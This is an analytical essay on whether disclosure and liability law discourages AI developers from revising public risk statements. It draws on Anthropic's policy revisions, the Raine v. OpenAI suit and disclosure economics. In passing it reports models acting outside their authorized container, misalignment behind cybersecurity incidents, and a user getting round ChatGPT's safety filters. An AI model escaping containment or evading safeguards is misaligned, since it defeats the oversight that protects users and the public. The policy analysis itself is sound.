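# Do disclosure laws discourage AI developers from updating their public statements about risk?

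## What AI developers say publicly about risk, and what a revision is

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish accounts of the dangers those models might pose. They describe what a model could help a criminal or a hostile state do, how they test for such abilities, what safeguards they use, and how much risk they think remains. They did this voluntarily for years, but lawmakers have since added duties. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and to comply with it, and the European Union has a code of practice for developers under its AI Act. Older laws against misleading investors and consumers also apply to AI companies.

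Knowledge of these dangers goes out of date quickly. A company may replace a model within months of testing it, and a single incident can overturn a judgment that looked sound a month earlier. So much of a risk statement's value depends on whether the developer updates it when the facts change. A disclosure law (one that requires a company to tell people something, or punishes it for misleading them) could discourage updates, because a new statement can look like an admission that the old one was wrong. It could also encourage them, because leaving an outdated statement in place can mislead people.

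### The kinds of public risk statement

A *public risk statement* is anything a developer tells the public about how dangerous its models are or how it manages the danger. The most formal kind is the *safety framework*, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. It typically describes an alarming capability, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree produce a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developer will have in place once a model has that capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All twelve policies include some provision for updates.

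The oldest of these policies is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dates from September 2023 and reached its ninth version, numbered 3.4, in July 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this policy voluntary. It publishes a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 and other legal requirements. In a footnote to the voluntary policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in that policy in the plain sense, not a statutory one.

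A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a model for writing software. The model scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting real weaknesses in web applications, compared with 87% for its predecessor. It is the first model that OpenAI has treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI says it has no definitive evidence that the model reaches that level, but could not rule it out.

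Besides the system cards they release with models, developers publish risk reports on a schedule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues for an overall level of risk from each threat across the company's models. Anthropic commits to publishing a report every three to six months. Each one describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, so its information may be a month old when the report comes out.

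People at these companies also speak in their own names. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" but that developers need to slow down. The essay also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In September, an Anthropic researcher had said more bluntly that there was a more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

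Investor filings are the newest source of AI developers' public statements about risk. Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission that lists *risk factors*, or warnings of what could harm the company. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

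### Facts, opinions, forecasts and promises

Most of these documents contain several kinds of statement, which the law treats differently. A statement of fact describes something a reader could in principle check. For example, OpenAI states that it ran only 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges because of problems with its test infrastructure. If it had run 20, that statement would be false, and laws against misleading people apply most easily to false statements of fact.

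The label "High" is harder to check, and so is "very low," the rating Anthropic's February 2026 report gave to the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. Among other things, it criticized the rigor of the argument and Anthropic's interpretation of its results. The rating is an opinion, because two informed parties can disagree about it after seeing much the same evidence. An opinion can still mislead, for instance if the speaker does not hold it or withholds facts that weigh against it, but a court will not usually call it false just because an expert disagrees.

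A forecast, such as the researcher's "more than 10%", is about the future, so nobody can show that it is true or false when it is made. US securities law calls statements about plans, forecasts and expectations *forward-looking statements* and protects many of them under certain conditions.

A promise commits the speaker to doing something, as when Anthropic says it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. A company that makes a promise sincerely and later drops it has not lied, and in many settings there are no legal consequences. This changes if the company never meant to keep the promise, or if a contract or statute makes it binding. SB 53 does something similar to the latter by requiring large developers to "comply with" the frameworks it makes them publish.

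A developer's statement about risk is often of two kinds at once, such as a promise and a forecast. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside hackers in its reward program combined, by January 1, 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had "moderate confidence" of success and finished in October, almost three months early. The goal resembles a promise because it has a deadline, but it also resembles a forecast because Anthropic stated how confident it was. A cautious lawyer would prefer to call it a forecast, and Anthropic's policy describes such goals as "not hard commitments."

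### Four kinds of revision

A *revision* is a public change to an earlier risk statement. Anthropic dates and logs the changes to its policy, so its revisions are easy to use as examples.

Sometimes a developer raises its stated risk. In its February 2026 report, the first under the current form of its policy, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low." (Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.) In a report that spring, Anthropic kept that rating but added that the risk was higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

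A developer can also lower the stated risk. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the levels it had originally considered, did not require those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead.

Another kind of revision is loosening a promise, where the company changes what it will do about a risk but may not change its stated level of risk. The same October 2024 update extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed at the time that it had finished its latest round three days late, and argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed work. In July 2026 it narrowed the group of employees who must receive the fully unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.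 By far the largest loosening came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its commitment to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what rival developers did, citing what those rivals might do.

The mildest kind of revision clarifies wording. After the February rewrite, readers told Anthropic that a passage about AI doubling the rate of progress could mean either that AI capabilities gained per year would double or that researchers would become twice as productive. In April the company specified that it meant capabilities gained per year.

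Even that example is somewhat ambiguous. On its website, Anthropic said the April changes did not significantly alter the substance of the policy. In the policy's changelog, it called them "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that the new definition involved "some substantive changes." Developers usually label their own revisions, and they have an obvious reason to prefer the milder label.

### How a legal rule bears on a revision

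*Liability* is legal responsibility for a harm or a breach of duty. A company that is liable may have to pay compensation or a fine, or obey a court's order. Even when nobody sues, fear of liability can lead a developer to withhold a lawful statement that would have been useful to the public. This is called a *chilling effect*.

Most disclosure rules cover only what is *material*, meaning important enough to affect the decisions of the audience that the law protects, whether investors, consumers or a regulator. Shortly after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.8, it corrected the description of one test to say that the model had an unlimited budget of tokens (the units of text it processes), not a limit of one million. Few people would have decided anything differently because of that correction. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats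 with its bioweapon filters off* describes a more serious disclosure that the company made that August. The filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons had not covered a large body of contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. That gap might well have mattered to a government relying on the filters.

The filter gap already existed in February 2026, so a statement that month that the filters covered every use of the models would have been wrong from the start. A legal obligation to fix such a statement is a *duty to correct*. A *duty to update* covers a statement that was right when the company made it but has since become misleading, for example if a model began to misbehave only after a fair and favorable assessment. A duty to update is more demanding because the company has to keep checking its old statements.

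A *safe harbor* is a rule that shields a statement or an act from liability if it meets specified conditions. For example, a legislature might protect a forecast as long as the company labels it as one and warns what could make it wrong.

The details of a rule determine which revisions it discourages. Suppose a statute fines developers for publishing a risk rating lower than their evidence supports, but not for publishing one that is too high. A developer whose rating is "low" then gets reassuring test results and comes to believe that "very low" is accurate. If it publishes the new rating, it could be fined if a regulator reads the results differently. It avoids that risk by keeping the old rating. The statute therefore discourages developers from lowering their ratings, while giving those with bad news a strong reason to raise theirs promptly. If injured people could also use a raised rating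 as evidence that the earlier one was false, raising a rating would carry legal risk too, and developers might be tempted to wait. Either version of the statute might leave clarifications of wording unaffected.

### Who depends on current statements

Businesses and individuals decide what to trust a model with based partly on what its developer has published. That information can be wrong when it is first published. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment that severe. Users who had relied on the earlier assessments could learn of the problem only from a revision or an incident.

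Governments are in a similar position when they lack the power or staff to inspect the models themselves. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained to Amodei in September 2026 that Anthropic's answers about the incidents were insufficient. Because the company had the logs, he had asked it, among other things, how often in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its authorized container, the closed environment meant to confine it.

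Rival developers also read one another's statements, and those statements can affect whether Anthropic releases a model. Under its current policy, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match their overall precautions and delay its own models until it does. An outdated safety claim could lead Anthropic to think a competitor's case is stronger or weaker than it is.

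Changes to promises draw a separate complaint. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Those people benefit if the company keeps its promises, but if it is going to abandon one, they also benefit from being told early and plainly.

### The question

The question is whether a disclosure rule makes developers revise their public statements about risk later, less often or more vaguely than they would without it. The answer may differ among the four kinds of revision, and a rule may instead make developers revise sooner, more often or more precisely.

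It is hard to tell whether a disclosure rule discourages revisions, because nobody can observe how the same developer would have acted without the rule. Five of the nine versions of Anthropic's policy date from 2026, which shows that a developer facing new legal duties can revise often, but not how often the company would have revised otherwise, in a year when its models were also changing fast. Delay also has to be measured against a baseline. A company that reports every three to six months will publish some bad news months late even without legal concerns, so the informative cases are those where it held the news past its own schedule or past the point when it would otherwise have disclosed it.

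Vagueness is the hardest of the three to attribute to the law. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern." A reader cannot tell from that sentence whether the threshold rose or fell, though Anthropic also posted a marked-up copy showing every change. Developers can also have sound technical reasons for being less specific. In 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical testing rules with general ones because, it said, specific methods go out of date. A developer worried about liability might make the same edit, or might never publish a number and so have nothing to revise.

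## The view that legal exposure discourages revision

SB 53 prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. After California's governor signed the law in September 2025, a commenter on an online forum objected that any statement about catastrophic risk might later count as misleading, which gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. The commenter thought it was probably even safer for companies to say nothing at all in interviews and blog posts, but admitted to not knowing what works in court. The commenter expected the problem to be worst when a company's views contradicted prevailing opinion, as some people's did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

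Another participant replied that the law also requires developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their risk assessments for particular models, so they cannot completely avoid the subject of catastrophic risk. This participant agreed that the ban would do more harm than good if it were the law's only provision, but thought a penalty for false statements made in bad faith was worth having if companies had to give enough detail. The participant thought SB 53 probably did require enough detail, depending on how the state implemented it.

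The first commenter conceded that the law might do good overall where it forces disclosure, and claimed only that it gives companies an incentive to keep quiet, whatever else it contains. Nothing offsets that incentive for podcasts and blog posts, which companies don't have to make. Someone else objected that companies already had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That is true, but a new law can still strengthen those reasons.

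The exchange was about silence in general, but much of it also applies to revisions. A law can force a company to publish a risk assessment and still leave the company some choice about when to revise it, how precisely to word the change, and whether to mention the change elsewhere.

### How a revision creates legal risk

Suppose a developer raises its rating of a risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, as Anthropic did in 2026, and someone who was hurt in May sues. The injured person's lawyer can show the jury both ratings and say the company has admitted the first one was wrong. The company may have a good answer, such as that February's rating was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it has to explain this through expert witnesses, which is harder than making the accusation.

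The August rating also helps the lawyer establish what the company knew and when. The company must have had its new evidence before it published, so the lawyer will ask for the test logs and emails from the preceding months. The timing matters because courts generally treat a company more harshly for ignoring a danger it knew about than for missing one. If the company had not announced the change, the lawyer would have no obvious date to work back from.

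A revision is also a new statement that somebody can sue over. If the revised estimate also turns out to be too optimistic, the developer has misled people twice, the second time after re-examining the question. This danger is greatest when a developer lowers its stated risk or announces that it has fixed a problem.

Vague wording reduces all of these dangers. If the February report had said that the company's safeguards were "appropriate in light of current evidence," the company could have repeated the phrase in August. A lawyer could not have shown the jury that the company changed its mind on a particular date, and would have struggled to prove the phrase false. Developers are aware of the general problem, and Anthropic has warned investors that its risk statements may be used in litigation.

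### Raine v. OpenAI

The most detailed example of plaintiffs using revisions is a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. They sued in August, and their law firm, Edelson PC, filed a longer complaint in October. The *First Amended Complaint* relies heavily on changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

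The firm traces three versions of those rules. From July 2022, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. OpenAI changed the rules in May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o, the model Raine used. Under the new version, ChatGPT was to give distressed users a space to feel heard, direct them to crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation." In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it instead in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

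Edelson PC argues that OpenAI deliberately removed a safeguard to keep people using the product. A reader more sympathetic to OpenAI could answer that the 2022 wording covered harmful content and did not plainly forbid all discussion of suicide, as the firm contends it did. The firm acknowledges in the complaint that the February 2025 version still told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the amended complaint, omits that acknowledgment and describes the same edit as downgrading the ban on encouragement. A developer that publishes its rules has to expect an opponent to read each edit in the worst plausible way.

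According to *News Alert*, the edits also changed the legal theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. TIME (2025) reported that this change could increase the damages, and that the family's lawyers would have to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. A public series of dated rules helps them argue this.

But the Model Spec edits are weaker support for the chilling-effect view than they appear. The lawyers allege that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions for the worse, and they cite the published rules as evidence. If the prospect of such a suit makes a company hesitate to relax a safeguard, the law is working as intended. The public loses useful information only if the company relaxes the safeguard anyway and stops publishing its rules.

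The lawyers' use of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, supports the view better. OpenAI had previously tested GPT-4o on single questions, and it scored 100% in one self-harm category. For the new card, OpenAI tested models over several rounds of conversation, which is closer to how people use them, and GPT-4o's score fell to 73.5%. Safety researchers want developers to replace easy tests with realistic ones and to report how badly older models do on them. Edelson PC cites the result as evidence that the original testing was defective and that OpenAI had "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores." A company that feared this argument could have run the new test only on the new model.

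OpenAI also acknowledged in a blog post on August 26, the day the Raines first sued, that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The family's lawyers treat this as an admission of knowledge. They argue that OpenAI either found the weakness before releasing GPT-4o and released the model anyway, or found it in the following months and concealed it. But they also attack the post for coming so late, which they could not have done if OpenAI had published it promptly.

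The complaint also quotes informal remarks, the kind that most worried the forum commenter. In a September 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that about 1,500 people a week probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. The lawyers present this rough guess as agreement that the company faces an epidemic. A month later, Altman posted that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions. The lawyers deny that it had mitigated anything, so his update gave them another statement to attack. Altman made both remarks after the Raines sued, which suggests that a lawsuit does not stop everyone from commenting publicly.

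OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. It told the court that Raine had misused ChatGPT and worked around its safety filters, and that the model had directed him to help more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. OpenAI (2025) also objected that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California (2026), in its *Order re: Petition for Coordination*, grouped the case with eleven others and paused them all until a trial judge took over. The pause covered arguments about whether the complaints were legally sound, so the court had not yet tested the family's use of the revisions. A company deciding whether to publish an update may still be deterred, because even a weak accusation is expensive to defend against.

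State governments read developers' statements just as closely. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accused OpenAI and Altman personally of deceptive practices, citing their marketing of ChatGPT as safe and reliable. In a footnote, the state's lawyers even record an edit that has little to do with safety: OpenAI once described ChatGPT's memory feature as making it "more helpful as you chat" and later as making responses "more relevant and personalized."

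*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly over what they call unfounded claims of safety. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also brought a consumer protection case. The eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also cite a pledge to spend a larger share of computing power on safety research, which they say OpenAI did not fulfill. After reading those complaints, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to admit less and avoid measurable promises.

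All these suits rest mainly on older laws about dangerous products, deceptive marketing and privacy, so developers would still be exposed to them if SB 53 were repealed. If fear of lawsuits is keeping developers quiet, a new disclosure law adds to an existing pressure.

### Why Rule 407 protects few revisions

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 addresses a similar problem in American law. If a shop repairs a broken step after a customer falls, the customer cannot use the repair as proof that the step was dangerous. The rule exists so that owners are not afraid to make repairs. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a plaintiff cannot use a later measure that would have made the injury less likely as proof of negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. The rule evidently rests on the central premise of the chilling-effect view, that companies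 will be slower to improve things if their improvements can be used against them.

The rule covers only changes made after the injury, according to its drafting committee's notes in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). OpenAI edited its Model Spec in May 2024 and February 2025, before Raine died, so the rule would not keep either edit from a jury. This limit matters for AI developers because a company that revises its statements several times a year cannot know which revisions will precede someone's injury.

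The later measure must also be one that would have made the injury less likely, which excludes most loosened promises and lowered risk ratings. There is a better case for protecting a raised rating, which resembles a stronger warning label, but federal courts disagree about how broadly the rule applies even to product makers. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2022) contrasts two cases. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2007), a woman blamed a cooling device for damaging her toe after surgery. She wanted jurors to know that the manufacturer had since added a warning against continuous use. An appeals court upheld the decision to exclude the new label and called the manufacturer's motive for the change irrelevant.

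In *In re Davol* (2021), a case about surgical mesh, a trial judge required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure. The judge reasoned that without this requirement, the rule could cover something a company did ten years afterward. Under that approach, a developer that raised a rating because of routine tests unconnected with the plaintiff's injury might get no protection. A test result such as GPT-4o's 73.5% might not qualify under either approach, because measuring a danger is different from reducing it.

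A court can still admit evidence of a revision that the rule covers if it is offered for another purpose. If an OpenAI witness testified that no better test had been feasible in 2024, the family could try to rebut that testimony with the better test that OpenAI later ran. The rule also applies only in federal court, and the Raine case and the states' suits are in state courts. Many states have similar rules, including California (Evidence Code section 1151).

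These rules govern what a jury may consider at trial, but lawyers can still cite a revision in a complaint, where reporters and other potential plaintiffs can read it. Edelson PC devoted a part of its complaint to what OpenAI did after the family sued, and dismissed the company's new parental controls as cosmetic.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer has published a specific claim that its model gives almost no help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. New internal tests suggest that the model gives considerably more, and nobody outside the company knows this. If the developer revises the claim, it expects to lose $20 million in sales. It also estimates a 2% chance that plaintiffs will use the revision as an admission and win an extra $500 million in damages. Two percent of $500 million is $10 million, so the expected cost of revising is $30 million.

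If the developer stays silent, it estimates a 10% chance that the results come out, which would cost it $200 million in damages and lost business plus a $1 million fine. The expected cost of silence is therefore $20.1 million, and the developer stays silent.

Now suppose that outside audits double the chance of discovery to 20%. The expected cost of silence rises to $40.2 million, and the developer revises. Any chance of discovery above about 15% would be enough. Raising the fine would be much less effective. With a 10% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of silence, and the fine would have to exceed $100 million before the developer revised.

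The fear of extra damages accounts for only a third of the cost of revising. If lawmakers removed that fear, the cost would fall to $20 million, just below the $20.1 million cost of silence, and the developer would revise. But if revising reduced sales slightly more, the developer would stay silent even with no legal risk. So anyone who blames the law for a developer's silence has to show that commercial motives would not have caused it anyway.

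The developer also had an earlier option, which was never to make the specific claim. Suppose it had written only that it tests its models rigorously and uses suitable safeguards. The new results would not contradict that, so it would have nothing to revise. If the results came out, it might lose $50 million instead of $201 million, because plaintiffs could not point to a plainly false statement. The expected costs once the bad results arrive would be:

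| | 10% chance of discovery | 20% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the specific claim | $30 million | $30 million |
| Leave the specific claim in place | $20.1 million | $40.2 million |
| Have made only a vague claim | $5 million | $10 million |

If the chance of discovery doubles, the developer will revise this time. But the amount it would have saved by being vague from the start also rises, from $15.1 million to $20 million, which gives it more reason to be vague about its next model.

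Replacing specific wording with vague wording is riskier than being vague from the start, because the new version can be compared with the old one. Edelson PC accuses OpenAI of replacing a clear refusal rule with "vague and contradictory instructions," an accusation it could not have made if OpenAI had never published a clear rule.

Developers have a reason to be specific when customers pay for detailed assurances, and a law can require them to be. The reply in the forum exchange relied on such a legal requirement, so the reply's strength depends on how much detail regulators demand. Interviews and blog posts have no required minimum of detail, so a developer can still be vague in them or say nothing.

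## The views that law prompts revision, or matters little

The developer in the worked example stayed silent because it put the chance of discovery at 10%. People who think the law encourages revision would object that the chance grows the longer the secret has to last. An employee may quit and talk, an outside tester may repeat the experiment, or a criminal may show what the model can do. If the chance is 10% in each three-month period, it reaches 19% after six months and 34% after a year. Revising is better for the developer when the chance is above about 15%, so silence is the worse choice if it has to last even six months.

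### The legal risk of an outdated claim

Silence can also make later lawsuits worse. Suppose a developer learns in March that a safeguard doesn't work but admits it only in September. Someone hurt in January can argue that the company should have known, while someone hurt in June can make the far more serious accusation that it did know and let customers go on believing the old claim. Announcing the problem in March would have given the January victim some useful evidence but greatly weakened the June victim's case. A lawyer who considers both effects might well advise the company to publish.

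The Raine family's lawyers alleged that OpenAI's blog post admitted the danger and that it came too late. People who think the law prompts revision expect the accusation of lateness to cost developers more than the accusation based on the admission.

A developer that plans to replace its model in four months may still risk staying silent, since it has to keep the secret only that long. People the model has already hurt keep their claims after it is replaced, but the secret is then less likely to be discovered.

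*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, draws on the history of cigarettes. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in 1954 they paid for public statements stressing that the science was uncertain. Lawsuits eventually brought the research to light. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, and paid an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years. The report concludes that opacity about a product's safety can lead to avoidable, costly litigation, though it doesn't suggest that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives.

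The settlement is a weaker example than its size suggests, because it came 44 years after the 1954 campaign, when most of the executives who chose silence had presumably retired. The law punished the companies heavily but did not make them correct their statements when that would have helped smokers most. A large but distant legal risk may do little to change what a company publishes this year.

### Documentation as a defense

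Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Catastrophic Liability* that openness protects a careful company. They begin with how American courts judge negligence, which means taking less care than one reasonably should. In a 1932 case, a tugboat without a working radio receiver lost cargo. Tugboats commonly went without receivers at the time, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo.

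Kierans and colleagues infer that a court could hold an AI developer to a sensible published standard even if few rivals follow it. Their main candidate is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Among many other suggestions, the framework's companion guide for generative AI suggests that companies have a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risks.

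A developer that records its tests and the reasons for its decisions can show a court that it met such a standard. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability. Such records can also make insurance easier to get. Kierans and colleagues recommend that AI developers document every capability they discover, including unexpected ones. A company that follows this advice would treat a revised risk statement as part of its record of taking care.

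But a developer could keep much of this record, however thorough, for a future trial without publishing it, which would leave the public no better informed.

Kierans and colleagues say that when companies publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to a voluntary standard, they strengthen the case that reasonable care requires it. This gives companies that have made such a commitment a reason to honor it, but it also gives companies that haven't a reason to stay vague, as the chilling-effect view predicts.

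### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a separate argument that companies will reveal bad news even when no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, and *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) surveys the research that followed.

Suppose many developers have models with safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each developer knows its own score and must tell the truth if it says anything, and customers pay more for safer models. If every developer kept quiet, customers would assume an average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing its score. Customers would then know that the silent developers all scored below 50 and would assume an average of 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too. This continues until only the lowest-scoring developer has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call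 this process *unraveling*.

Unraveling stops early if publishing itself reduces a developer's payoff, as Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose the reduction is equivalent to 10 points. If everyone below some cutoff *t* stays silent, customers assume that silent developers average *t*/2. A developer at the cutoff gets *t* − 10 by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent, and these are equal when *t* is 20. Developers that score below 20 therefore say nothing, although customers correctly guess that they average 10.

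The cost Verrecchia finds most compelling is giving valuable information to rivals, but an expected cost from lawsuits would also raise the cutoff for disclosure. A penalty for silence would lower it. If publishing costs *c* and silence carries an expected penalty of *s*, the cutoff becomes 2(*c* − *s*). With *c* at 10, a penalty of 4 lowers the cutoff from 20 to 12, and a penalty of 10 restores full disclosure.

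In terms of the formula, people who think the law discourages revision believe it mainly raises *c*, while those who think it prompts revision believe it mainly raises *s*. Someone who thinks the law matters little would say that the amounts it adds to *c* and *s* are both tiny compared with the commercial part of *c*.

Another obstacle, which Ronald Dye identified in 1985, is that customers may not know whether a company has any news to hide. If publishing is again free but customers think there is only a 50% chance that a given developer has tested its model, developers with scores below about 41 can stay silent and pass for developers that haven't tested. If customers put the chance at 90%, the cutoff falls to about 24.

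Dye's point is important for revisions because outsiders seldom know whether a developer has new results. A rule requiring developers to test and report on fixed dates would remove much of this doubt. If a developer then didn't publish a report, readers would have good reason to suspect bad news.

The theory also assumes that companies tell the truth when they do speak. Verrecchia notes that economists usually justify this assumption on the grounds that lying can lead to litigation and ruin a professional reputation. Laws against false statements therefore support unraveling, because customers would have little reason to believe a good score if companies could safely invent one.

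In some of these models, vague wording doesn't help a company either. A manager who expects earnings of exactly $1 a share may truthfully say "at least $1," but investors assume the lowest figure that fits the words. Equally suspicious readers would take "appropriate safeguards" to mean the weakest safeguards that anyone could call appropriate.

Real readers are more trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. On average, the informed players accurately predicted how the others would react. Users of AI models rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a silent developer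 knew.

It can also be unclear which news is bad. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) concerns companies that are unsure of their audience's preferences, as AI developers often are. A high score on a hacking test may attract customers in computer security but alarm a regulator, so neither group can safely infer from a developer's silence whether the score was high or low.

Most of this research is about companies that have said nothing. A developer that fails to revise has usually left a reassuring statement on its website, and readers have to notice how old it is before they become suspicious. Unraveling is therefore likely to be weaker for revisions than for first disclosures, unless readers know when the next report is due.

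### The promise that Anthropic dropped

The remaining view is that developers decide what to say based mainly on competition, cost, reputation and politics, and that disclosure law makes little difference either way. Its best evidence is version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic released on February 24, 2026.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) described capability levels and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause development and deployment. Version 3.0 dropped the pause and turned some of the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. In their place, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. It kept its existing safeguards, as Williams and Freund emphasize in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis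 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, had pushed for the change for about a year. Many people understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would soon have to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capability levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such strong defenses in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models severely enough to have a similar effect.

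He also thought that a pause by one company would achieve little. Some competitors would treat it as an opportunity to get ahead, and governments showed little interest in making everyone slow down. He did not expect a clear moment of danger that would persuade them to. In May 2025, Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected this uncertainty to last a long time, and feared that a company that paused in the meantime would look alarmist.

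Karnofsky's most relevant reason is that he expected Risk Reports to be more honest if their findings did not trigger a pause or slowdown. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have had that result, which could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think the company had actually made unreasonable judgments.

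Williams and Freund describe the same incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, and note that it could have misled the public about the risk. They also point out that keeping the promise and relying on its exceptions would have created a similar problem. The old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was moving ahead without equivalent ones. To use that exception, Anthropic would have wanted to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

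So a company's promise to itself can discourage candor even without a law. The promise makes one particular finding very expensive for the company, which also decides whether that finding is true. A statute can create the same problem, but a long pause would cost a leading AI developer far more than the fines in SB 53.

The history of version 3.0 also suggests that companies can be slow to revise for ordinary reasons. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose comments thezvi reproduces, recalled that staff could follow early discussions of something like the new approach by January 2025. The old promise therefore stayed public for about 13 months while people inside the company discussed replacing it. Thomas blamed long-delayed drafts and the ambiguity of the earlier versions, and said there was no single moment when the company formally decided to change course.

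### The critics' reply

Most critics of version 3.0 did not ask Anthropic to keep the old promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, called the old policy unworkable and agreed that abandoning it was right, but he objected that the company had benefited from a promise it then broke. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not give in to temptation.

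Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, said that Anthropic and its staff had benefited from the commitments by using them to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. If he is right, no later announcement, however candid, could make up for what the critics and recruits lost.

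Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded part of this. He said that he and many other employees had shown poor judgment in 2023 and 2024 by making the commitments sound much more ironclad than version 3.0 did. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn. He said that stopping model training would not have helped anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead."

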